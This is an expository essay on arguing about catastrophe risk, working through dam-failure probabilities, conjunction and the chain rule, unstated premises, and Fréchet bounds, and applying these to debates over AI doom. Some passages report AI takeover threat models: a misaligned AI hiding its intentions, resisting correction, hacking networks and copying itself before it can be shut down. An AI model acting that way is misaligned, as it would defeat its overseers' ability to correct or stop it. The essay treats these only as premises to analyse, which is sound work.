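# Informal and formal probabilistic arguments about catastrophe: unstated premises and the conjunction of probabilities

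## Two ways of arguing about a catastrophe

People usually argue either informally or formally about whether a catastrophe will happen. In an informal argument, they describe how the disaster would unfold, compare it with earlier disasters and reach an overall judgement. In a formal argument, they list the claims that would have to be true, give each a probability and combine the probabilities by a rule. Engineers argue in both ways about dams and nuclear plants, as do physicists about particle colliders, and much of the recent debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In all these fields, a catastrophe often requires several things to go wrong together, and people easily lose track of how many there are or combine their probabilities badly.

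### One dam, argued twice

Suppose an earth dam stands above a small town. Its reservoir belongs to a power station that pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through turbines when electricity is expensive. A worried resident argues like this.

The dam is seventy years old, and its builders had only a few decades of river records to go on. Winter storms have grown heavier since. Sooner or later one of them will send more water down the valley than the reservoir can hold, and the water will go over the top. An earth dam does not survive that, because running water carries the soil away, so the town will flood.

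An engineer answers with a list, which covers the next fifty years:

1. A flood large enough to threaten the dam arrives: 0.4.
2. If such a flood arrives, the reservoir rises over the crest: 0.25.
3. If water runs over the crest, the dam breaches: 0.5.

The product of the three numbers is 0.05, or one chance in twenty. The numbers are invented, but the steps come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Probability and Statistics*, a chapter of the manual that the US agency's engineers use to judge the safety of dams.

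Both people describe the same three-step chain of events, but the resident expresses the steps as "sooner or later", "will go over the top" and "does not survive that". A reader who finds each phrase plausible may think the flood is close to certain.

### The terms and the arithmetic

Each of the engineer's numbers is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In the textbook chapter *Probability*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey ties credences to prices. Someone whose credence in past life on Mars is 0.1 should think one dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays ten dollars if there was life and nothing otherwise. Likewise, the engineer should think five cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a flood destroys the dam.

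The three steps are premises, the claims that support an argument's conclusion. An argument is valid when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Bureau of Reclamation illustrates the difference with this argument: all dams reduce flood risk; John Rapids is a dam; so John Rapids reduces flood risk. The argument is valid but unsound, since many dams exist only for navigation or power. John Rapids might still reduce flood risk, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. The resident's argument is also valid, but its validity does not raise the engineer's credence that all three premises hold, which stays at 0.05.

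"A flood comes, and the water tops the dam, and the dam breaches" is a conjunction, a claim that is true only if every part of it is true. An argument that needs all of its premises in this way is a conjunctive argument. For two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B supposing that A is true. The engineer's 0.25 is the conditional probability of overtopping supposing the flood has come, which is different from the probability of overtopping at some point in fifty years. Estimators find this distinction hard to keep in mind. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a companion chapter on diagrams that branch at each uncertain step, reminds them that to judge whether erosion inside a dam would continue, they must assume that a flaw exists and that erosion has already begun, however improbable both may be.

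Two claims are independent when learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If a second dam on another continent also has a 0.4 chance of a large flood, the chance that both dams face one is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the second dam is instead on the same river, one storm can fill both reservoirs. If a flood at the first dam then makes a flood at the second 0.9 likely, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 would understate that chance by more than half.

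In the Bureau's example, the dam can also fail without a flood, if the operators mishandle the pumps and overfill the reservoir. If the chance of this overfilling is 0.05 when no flood comes, the pump route has a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015. The claim "the dam fails through a flood or through the pumps" is a disjunction, which is true if at least one of its parts is true. An argument in which any one of several routes is enough is a disjunctive argument. The probability that the dam fails by either route is 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.065. The two probabilities can simply be added because one route requires a flood and the other requires that there be none. When both parts of a disjunction can be true together, the overlap must be subtracted so that it isn't counted twice. For example, the chance that at least one of the two dams on different continents faces a flood is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16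 = 0.64. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that real disasters tend to mix conjunctive and disjunctive structures, as this dam does, since it fails if every event in the flood chain occurs or if every event in the pump chain does.

The last piece is the law of total probability. Divide the future into cases of which exactly one will happen. The probability of any claim is then its conditional probability in each case, weighted by the probability of that case and added up. For water over the crest the cases are flood and no flood:

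P(overtopping) = 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.13

### What makes an argument informal or formal

An argument can end in a number and still be informal. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 numerical claims about human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar disasters. Of the sources behind these claims, 45% relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. In the simplest version, which the literature calls a "holistic" assessment, a person makes an overall judgement from everything they know, as the resident does, and expresses it as a number.

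A formal argument has listed premises, stated probabilities and a rule for combining them. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can therefore check whether the argument obeys the laws of probability. The Fallacy Files' *Probabilistic Fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work on errors of reasoning, counts a probabilistic argument as invalid when its inference breaks those laws. If the engineer gave 0.05 to failure by flood and 0.03 to failure by any cause, the figures would be inconsistent, because failure by any cause includes failure by flood and can't be less probable.

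Estimates that use the same formula can still differ greatly if their inputs differ. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their inputs were so different that the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

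Dam engineers use prose and numbers together. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Building the Case* (2019), risk estimates are "little more than index values", useful for ranking dams but too imprecise to justify a decision alone. The engineer must also write a reasoned case, which "should not simply be a plausible story". One worked example concerns a dam on loose soil, twelve kilometres from an active fault. Several paragraphs on boreholes, clay layers and ground motion lead up to two conditional probabilities. The dam fails with probability 0.62 if an earthquake shakes it harder than 0.5g (half the acceleration of gravity), and with probability 0.38 if the shaking is between 0.3g and 0.5g. The example gives a total failure probability of 0.0035 a year.

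That total looks slightly wrong. In the example, shaking reaches 0.5g once in 500 years and 0.3g once in 170. Multiplying 0.62 by 1/500 and 0.38 by 1/170, then adding the results, gives the stated 0.0035, but the once-in-170-years figure already includes the strongest earthquakes, so they are counted twice. Counting each earthquake once gives about 0.0027. Readers can find this mistake because the example gives its numbers, but they could not find a comparable one in the sentence "the dam would probably not survive a strong earthquake".

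Prose can also lay out a conjunction. Another of the Bureau's examples is an old dam that might erode from within. The Bureau lists what would have to happen: a continuous gap forms beside the spillway, water seeps through it fast enough to carry soil, the coarse outer fill fails to trap the soil, and attempts to stop the process fail. It then weighs eighty years without a serious seepage incident against the dam's poor construction and concludes, with low confidence, that the risk does not justify repairs. The argument multiplies no probabilities, but a critic could still attack any single step.

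### When there is nothing to count

Dams have failed often enough to provide a historical record. Foster, Fell and colleagues note that engineers can estimate the probability of internal erosion failure from either the historical performance of dams or event trees. They prefer event trees for all but preliminary work because a tree can account for the features of a particular dam. An engineer with both estimates can check one against the other.

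The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes, such as human extinction, have never happened, so past events cannot supply their probability. People therefore treat probability as a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency, and they need an argument to get from what they have observed to what they have not. One common method is decomposition, which splits the unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents. For example, Beard and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of four successive events to get the probability of nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962.

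The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence, but it is limited. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began work, physicists considered whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. They found that natural versions of the experiment had caused no disasters, and in one analysis they concluded that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million. As Kent stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, this is a bound, not an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and on current theory it is. Kent asks whether anyone who offers the bound alone as reassurance would be happy to go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. A record without catastrophes is also biased, because no one would be here to record a past extinction.

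For some hazards, analysts cannot even list what might happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this happens with advanced AI because analysts infer future dangers from past ones, and so leave out kinds of disaster that nobody has yet seen. They propose that some people first write and refine catastrophic scenarios, and that others then estimate the likelihoods and damages as an insurance underwriter would.

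With no frequency to correct it, an estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, and the law of total probability shows how much that can matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument:

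P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones.

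Soundness is itself a conjunction, since it requires an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Ord and colleagues think an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation is not unreasonable. At that rate, a report with ten such calculations has about a 1% chance of containing an error, if errors are independent.

Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a middling estimate of risk as raise it, but it will almost always raise an estimate of one in a billion, because practically any alternative is higher. The same formula lowers very high estimates. If an argument makes catastrophe 0.99 likely, but there is a 0.2 chance that the argument is unsound and a 0.1 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability drops to about 0.81.

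### How each kind of argument misleads

The danger in a prose argument is that nobody notices a conjunction. The resident's readers may judge the whole story by how likely its parts sound. A reassuring reply can have the same fault: "The forecasters will see the storm coming, the operators will lower the reservoir in time, and if they don't, the sirens will clear the town." The operators can only act in time if the forecast is good, the gates work and someone gives the order. The reply includes only the forecast. The working gates and the order are unstated premises, which are claims that an argument needs but leaves out.

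A calculation makes the conjunction explicit, but the product can still be wrong. If the engineer forgets to condition each step on the one before and multiplies the overall chances of flood (0.4), overtopping (0.13) and breach (0.065), the result is about 0.003, a fifteenth of the correct 0.05. Other mistakes make the figure too high. If operators would lower the reservoir in time in half the cases where it would otherwise overflow, and the engineer has not allowed for this in any step, the probability for the flood route should be 0.025 instead of 0.05.

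The choice of steps also affects the estimate. The Bureau of Reclamation tells its analysts to avoid trees in which the estimated risk falls just because branches were added. AI researchers discuss the same worry as the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) raises it against his own method, which lists premises leading to the disempowerment of humanity by power-seeking AI systems. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the combined probability further. But he also warns that if people use only a few premises, or forecast the conclusion directly, they can again overlook that several things must all be true for the conclusion to hold.

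## Unstated premises

In the dam dispute, the reassuring reply depends on the unstated premises that the gates will work and that the order will come in time. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. Its conclusion follows only when one or more unstated premises are added to the stated ones.

Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, translates Aristotle's example of a speaker who wants to show that an athlete named Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize. The speaker only has to say that Doreius won at the Olympics, because the audience knows that Olympic winners receive crowns and can add that premise themselves.

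Most everyday arguments leave a premise unstated. When Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. A gap in an argument about a catastrophe is therefore not a sign of bad faith. It matters when the audience would doubt the missing premise. Aristotle's example could omit that Olympic victors receive a crown because his audience already knew it, but many people might doubt that a dam's operators will get the order in time.

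### Premises people use and premises conclusions need

The philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished used assumptions from needed assumptions in 1982. A used assumption is an unstated reason on which the speaker actually relied, while a needed assumption is a proposition without which the argument would not be a good one (Burke 1985, *Unstated Premises*). Suppose the worried resident privately believes that the power company never spends money on safety. That may be a used assumption, but the conclusion that the town will flood doesn't need it. The conclusion does need the water to rise above the crest at some point, whether or not the resident has thought about it. An analyst identifies used assumptions by looking for what best explains the speaker's words, given what is known about the speaker and the context, but can identify needed assumptions from the argument's logic alone.

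Ennis also distinguished gap-fillers, which connect the premises to the conclusion, from back-ups, which support a premise already stated. Burke's example is "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." The gap-filler is that this wine is not sweet, and the back-up is that port is sweet. *What Is Implicit?* (Helgesson 2002) describes a further type in Ennis's scheme, the presupposition, which a statement or question needs in order to make proper sense. "Who will control the first superintelligence?" presupposes that there will be one and that somebody will control it.

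Burke points out that infinitely many propositions would fill any gap in an argument. The weakest is "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true". Every other successful gap-filler entails it, so none can be more probable. Suppose someone argues that a dam will stand for another fifty years because it has stood for seventy. The weakest gap-filler is "if this dam has stood for seventy years, it will stand for another fifty". A more general one is that any dam that lasts seventy years lasts fifty more. The most general is that "the future will be conformable to the past", which David Hume thought lay behind all reasoning from experience. Miller, in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, uses Hume's claim to illustrate how tempting it is to rescue an invalid argument by inventing a premise for it.

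The weakest premise that fills the gap doesn't help a critic, because it is as hard to judge as the original argument. The most general one is easy to attack, since heavier storms are a clear case of the future differing from the past. But showing that it is false may not refute the argument, because the dam's defender can fall back on a narrower premise that is still sufficient, for example that well-built dams with a large margin of spare capacity last another fifty years. Burke makes this objection to Thomas Schwartz's proposal that analysts should supply the most general premise that is still plausible.

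Philosophers disagree about whether arguments have any *necessary* unstated assumptions. Ennis and Stephen Norris said that they do not. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) defends criteria for finding them, and notes that tests such as the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, ask candidates to find them. The weakest assumption that fills the gap between the stated premises and the conclusion does seem necessary, because any other assumption that fills the gap entails it, but a more specific assumption needs further justification.

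Used assumptions are harder to identify, and may often not exist as thoughts. Hitchcock (1998), in *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?*, doubts that people leave out premises as often as textbooks suppose. In the later chapter he adds that people who reason privately have no sense of having left anything out, and no audience to leave it out for. On his view, usually no premise is missing. The person is following a rule, such as "x won at the Olympics, so x won a crowned contest", and a critic should ask whether the rule holds in other cases. This makes little difference to estimates of catastrophe, because a doubtful rule weakens the conclusion just as a doubtful premise would.

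Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994), in *What is an Assumption?*, reach a similar view from psychology. Someone boiling an egg "assumes" that the stove won't catch fire, that it won't turn into a wombat, and endless other things. Nobody stores all those sentences in their head. Delin and colleagues suggest that an assumption someone uses is a limit on what they consider. In one experiment, people had to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. Most people fail at first because they keep the lines inside the square. After one minute, the experimenter told one group of 15 that they were making a false assumption and told a second group of 15 nothing. The two groups' average solution times were almost identical. In a later experiment with seven different problems, advance warnings about false assumptions did not help either. These were small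 studies of puzzles, but they suggest that telling people to examine their assumptions does little good unless someone else can say which assumption to examine.

### Six assumptions about rapid AI doom

Two commenters on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running debate about AI risk, once tried to do this for each other. One of them, the critic, was attacking a specific argument, often called "foom". In this argument an AI system improves itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human intelligence, and it then almost certainly kills nearly everyone. The critic said that the complete argument has six premises:

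1. The AI has goals or values in the first place, unlike a tool such as a GPT language model.
2. Those values are misaligned, meaning that they are unfavourable to humanity, however subtly.
3. Nobody can detect or correct the misalignment.
4. The AI can keep its values stable while it modifies itself.
5. It modifies itself too fast for anyone to stop it.
6. Most misaligned values are highly dangerous in the superintelligence that results.

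The other commenter, the defender, replied that several of these assumptions are the same or are not needed. The defender first tried to merge the second and third, arguing that an AI that neither tries to kill everyone nor resists modification is already aligned, so a misaligned AI is by definition incorrigible (roughly, people can't correct it). The critic answered that corrigibility only means that an AI's values can be changed, and that a fully aligned AI would need no correction.

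Merging two premises into one by redefining a term doesn't change the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 0.8 chance of getting somewhat wrong values, and that if it does, there is a 0.5 chance that nobody can correct them. The chance of wrong values that nobody can correct is then 0.4. If a defender of the argument defines "misaligned" to include "uncorrectable", the single premise that results has a probability of 0.4, not 0.8. To justify a figure close to 0.8, the defender would have to show that wrong values can almost never be corrected, which can't be done by changing a definition.

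The defender then offered a better version, in which people might be able to correct an AI in principle but not know what to correct, or their corrections might cause new problems that are harder to notice. This version assumes only that nobody has solved alignment (getting an AI to have the intended goals) or interpretability (understanding what happens inside it). That assumption is a good reason to believe the third premise, but it can't replace the second, because an AI might turn out harmless even though nobody has a general method for making it so. Going from "nobody knows how to guarantee good values" to "the values are bad" requires a further premise, which neither commenter stated.

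The defender had a stronger case about speed. If an AI can hide its intentions, people may fail to stop it even when it improves slowly. The critic also said at one point that the process must be quick *or* surreptitious, which is a weaker premise than the fifth on the list and therefore more probable. But the critic was attacking the argument from rapid self-improvement, which includes speed, so the fifth premise belongs in it. A different argument for doom could omit that premise.

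The fourth premise also seems unnecessary, although neither commenter pursued the point. If a misaligned AI's values drift while it modifies itself, they will probably drift to other misaligned values, most of which are dangerous according to the sixth premise. But the list has no separate premise that the AI becomes many times smarter than humanity. That assumption appears only in the word "superintelligence" in the sixth premise. When the defender asked whether the critic had forgotten to include it, the critic agreed that it was part of the argument.

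### Short arguments and long ones

A second LessWrong exchange was about whether short arguments are more reliable than long ones. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner wrote that a good argument should fit into a sentence or two, because a longer one has more details that must all be true. One commenter objected that length depends largely on what the speakers already agree on, and that many sentences in a long argument explain or narrow down a claim without adding a condition for its truth. Another accepted both points but added that leaving a premise unsaid does not make the conclusion more likely. This commenter imagined an ideal version of each argument, with every premise the conclusion needs and nothing else, and held that the probability depends on that version regardless of how much of it the speaker states.

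The claim about unstated premises is correct. Leaving the gates and the order out of the reply about the dam shortens the reply but does not make the town any safer. The omission only changes what listeners notice, and it does no harm between two engineers who have just inspected the gates.

The ideal version is less secure, because Burke's infinitely many gap-fillers mean there is no single correct list of premises. An engineer can write "the water rises over the crest" as one premise or divide it into several, and the probability of the whole should stay the same. So the number of premises in an argument doesn't by itself show how improbable the conclusion is.

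The objection to Zoellner also holds up, with one qualification. A reader can test a sentence by supposing that it is false and asking what happens to the conclusion. The dam resident said that the builders had only a few decades of river records. If they had two centuries of records, the argument would be weaker, but heavier storms could still overwhelm the dam. If water could run over an earth dam without damaging it, the argument would fail. The conclusion therefore needs the claim about erosion, while the sentence about river records is a back-up. The qualification is that a false back-up still lowers the credence that the premise it supported deserves. Zoellner is therefore right that each added sentence is another place to make a mistake, but most such mistakes don't defeat the whole argument.

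Zoellner's opponent then gave a short argument for doom, for readers who already expect superintelligence within a few decades. The opponent argued that a superintelligence won't have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give current AI systems any particular values and most of the people building them don't regard this as a real problem. The opponent called this "self-evidently true". The commenter who had described the ideal version replied that this skipped most of the argument, and that there is no proof that coherent "human values" exist or that AIs will be agents driven by values.

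The argument needs one of the two missing premises, that the AI has goals, because a system without goals cannot have unfriendly ones. It is much less clear that the argument needs the other premise, that human values are coherent. If people's values conflict, building an AI that respects them could be even harder, and an AI can kill people whether or not their values are consistent. The critic may be right that such arguments assume coherent human values, but their conclusion does not need that assumption.

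### A reassuring argument with two premises missing

Arguments that AI will not destroy humanity also have gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rewrites them as numbered premises. One is called the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's very short version, the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since voiced concern about existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

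In the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, a dangerous superintelligence can arise only if people build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints. The conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues find the decision whether to build a superintelligence the most promising of these checkpoints, but they identify two unstated assumptions behind it. These are that people will recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and that they will cooperate to stop everyone from building it. People who don't recognise the danger won't know they have an opportunity to prevent it, and if developers don't cooperate, one can stop while another continues. The stated conclusion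 is also only that humans can prevent catastrophe, which leaves open whether they will.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new AI models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and that researchers still understand little about how the models work. On cooperation, they cite the six-month pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for in 2023. No leading laboratory joined. This is evidence of weak cooperation, but it concerns a single request, and companies might act differently if they all recognised an immediate danger, which is the situation the premise describes.

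The later checkpoints also depend on recognition, because someone who does not realise that a system is dangerous has no reason to withhold resources from it or switch it off. A single failure to recognise the danger could therefore make all five checkpoints fail, so they offer less protection than five independent safeguards would.

Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply also depends on unstated premises. The system must have network access and enough computing power to run copies elsewhere, and great intelligence must be enough to overcome practical obstacles. People must also not encounter a weaker form of the system first, one that makes clumsy and visible attempts. These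 premises may be true, but they do not follow from defining superintelligence as intellect far beyond the human level.

### Why readers supply different premises

Two careful readers can supply different unstated premises for the same argument. One reason is that they generalise in different directions. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. One reader supplies the premise that any recreational drug should be legal if it is no more dangerous than a legal one. Another supplies a broader premise, that anything should be legal if it is no more dangerous than something legal, and objects that this would abolish seat-belt laws, since hang gliding is legal and at least as dangerous as driving unbelted. The second reader has refuted a premise that the speaker probably did not intend.

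People also interpret the same words differently depending on their background. Helgesson notes that a phrase such as "sensible political ideas" implies very different things in different political groups, and that economists may make claims about model economies that outsiders take to be about real ones. The same happens with "AI." Someone who learned about the subject from theories of rational agents is likely to take "an advanced AI" to mean something with goals, without noticing that this is a premise. Someone who thinks of a chatbot or a translation program may not assume any goals, and then wonder why anyone expects the system to resist being switched off.

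Helgesson argues that an objection counts only if it applies to the most reasonable interpretation of a text, or one of the most reasonable. Otherwise a critic could refute any argument by giving it a foolish unstated premise, and its author could avoid any objection by changing that premise afterwards.

### What "likely" and "doom" mean

In the dispute over the six assumptions, the critic and the defender eventually found that they had been defending different conclusions. The critic had said early on that "likely" meant a probability above 90%. The defender had meant a lower probability, and agreed that neither doom nor a very rapid rise to superintelligence was 90% certain.

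Whether the argument needs a premise about speed depends on how probable doom must be to count as "likely". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doom has a probability of 0.95 if AI improves very fast and 0.5 if it improves slowly, because slow improvement gives people time to notice problems and fix them. If the chance of fast improvement is 0.3, the law of total probability gives an overall probability of doom of 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.64, so doom is more likely than not even though fast improvement is improbable. For the total to exceed 0.9, the chance of fast improvement would have to be above about 0.89. The argument therefore needs the premise "AI will almost certainly improve very fast" if "likely" means more than 90%, but not if it means more than 50%.

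The meaning of words such as "low" shifts in the same way. Zoellner put the probability of doom at 2–20% and called this "very low". Commenters did not dispute the number, but replied that it would still make AI the most important problem in the world. They had a different premise about how probable a catastrophe must be before it deserves attention.

The weakest conclusion is that doom is possible. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* reaches it from the premises that AI will probably change life on Earth with astonishing speed and that rapid change is hard to steer when many powerful parties want different things. The essay concludes only that the change *could* go very badly for people, and it explicitly avoids any claim about how likely that is. But a one-in-a-billion event is also possible, so a reader must add the premise that the probability is not tiny to reach the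 "nontrivial danger" of the title.

"Doom" is used just as loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and restricted their own definition of existential risk to human extinction. Under that definition, an argument that AI will take power from humanity needs the further premise that the AI would then let humanity die out. That premise might be unnecessary under a broader definition that includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the first LessWrong exchange, the defender also counted AI that destabilises the world and worsens existing dangers, which it could do without hostile goals. The critic called this a motte and bailey, the tactic of arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

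The same thing happens in arguments for reassurance. The Argument from Human Frailty, another of the three that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, starts from the premise that AI can only threaten humanity through human failings such as carelessness, greed or poor judgement. Its conclusion is that society should work on those failings and has little need to study scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which researchers working separately each behave sensibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that their lack of coordination was a human failing. But a definition of "failing" that broad covers every harm technology has ever done. The premise then becomes trivially true and gives no reason to ignore takeover scenarios, since failing to study them might be one of the failings.

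## How conjunction lowers a probability

Once someone has written out an argument's premises and defined their terms, they can ask how likely the premises are to all be true. That probability depends on how many premises there are, how probable each one is, and how much the truth of some changes the probability of others. This dependence between premises can matter more than their number.

### The chain rule

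The rule for two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), extends to three. Treat "A and B" as a single claim and apply the rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C|A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

A fourth claim adds the factor P(D|A and B and C), and so on for any number of claims. This is the chain rule. No factor can be greater than 1, so adding a premise never makes a conjunction more probable. The new premise lowers the probability unless it is certain given the earlier ones. For example, an engineer who has already written "water runs over the crest" can add "the reservoir is full" without lowering the product.

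The order in which the claims are considered doesn't affect their joint probability. The dam engineer gave 0.4 to a large flood and 0.25 to overtopping if the flood comes, so the probability of both is 0.1. The calculation can also start with the overall probability of overtopping, 0.13, and multiply it by the probability of a large flood given overtopping, which is 0.1/0.13, or about 0.77. The product is again 0.1.

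When A and B are independent, P(B|A) equals P(B), so the rule becomes P(A) × P(B). With three or more claims, multiplying their individual probabilities can give the wrong answer even if every pair is independent. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and let A be "the first lands heads", B "the second lands heads" and C "the two coins match". Each claim has a probability of 1/2, and any two of them are independent. But if A and B are both true, C must be true, so the probability of all three is 1/4, not the 1/8 that comes from multiplying the three probabilities.

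*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (2018) notes that assuming independence without justification can make the calculated probability of a conjunction too low or too high. It is too low when one claim makes another more likely, as a flood does overtopping, and too high when one makes another less likely. Suppose a resident fears that drought has cracked a dam's clay core and that the reservoir is full. If each condition holds in three years out of ten, multiplying gives 0.09, but reservoirs are seldom full in a drought, so the true figure is probably much lower.

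### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Often nobody knows how the premises depend on one another, but their separate probabilities still set limits on the probability of the conjunction. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable premise, because it is true only when that premise is true. People often break this rule when they judge how probable a story is. There is also a lower limit. The conjunction is false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of each premise's probability of being false. So the conjunction's probability is at least 1 minus that sum. If the sum is more than 1, the lower limit is zero.

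Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, demonstrates the lower limit on the probability of a conjunction with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for probabilities, the overlap is the probability that both claims are true. That probability is at least 0.7, which is 1 minus the combined doubts of 0.1 and 0.2, and at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

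Five premises with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability between 0.5 and 0.9. It is 0.9 if the premises are always all true or all false together, and 0.5 if no two can be false at once, because their separate 0.1 chances of being false then add up to 0.5. If the premises are independent, the joint probability is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

| Number of premises, each at 0.9 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
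|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.9 |

The range widens as premises are added, so the conclusion becomes less precise. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study this effect in several standard forms of argument.

These limits apply when 0.9 is the probability of each premise taken by itself. If 0.9 is the probability of each premise *given the ones before it*, the chain rule gives the conjunction a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, however the premises are related. A reader who finds five probabilities multiplied together therefore needs to know whether they are conditional in this way.

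Multiplying probabilities as if the premises were independent often gives a result close to the lowest possible joint probability. Five premises at 0.99 have a joint probability of at least 0.95, and independence gives 0.951. For five premises at 0.1, the lower limit is zero and independence gives 0.00001, but the true value could be as high as 0.1. In such cases, wrongly assuming independence can make an estimate far too low, but can make it too high by only a tiny amount.

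### Valid arguments with many premises

The lower limit also applies to the conclusion of a valid argument, because the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The philosopher Ernest Adams made it the starting point for a logic of uncertain premises.

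In Edgington's example, a student reads a notice that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then sees Bright hurrying away from the building and infers that Dullard will give it. If he is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure that Bright isn't lecturing, he should be at least 98% sure of his conclusion. A friend objects with the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets, it is almost certain of each ticket that it won't win, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is practically certain to be false. The theorem covers both cases because it limits the doubt about a conclusion to the sum of the doubts about its premises. Two doubts of 0.01 add up to 0.02, but a million doubts of one in a million add up to 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the lottery conclusion any probability above zero.

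Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that if an argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to 1. If ten such premises each have a probability of 0.9, the conclusion could have a probability of zero. They add that real arguments from many premises usually have some redundancy, so the conclusion still follows if a few premises are false.

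A telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats, illustrates this. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if at least 30 of the 629 gave a wrong answer. If each answer has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the doubts about all 1,000 answers add up to 10, so the theorem sets no useful limit on the doubt about the exact figure. A refined version of the theorem divides the doubt about each premise by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would make the argument invalid. For the weaker conclusion, that size is 30, so the doubt is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 0.21.

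The conclusion "at least 600" therefore has a probability of at least 0.79, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is practically certain, because only about six of the 629 answers are expected to be wrong. Adams and Levine treat independence as an assumption that needs empirical evidence. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is logically valid but its conclusion is probable only under this further assumption.

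### A hidden common factor

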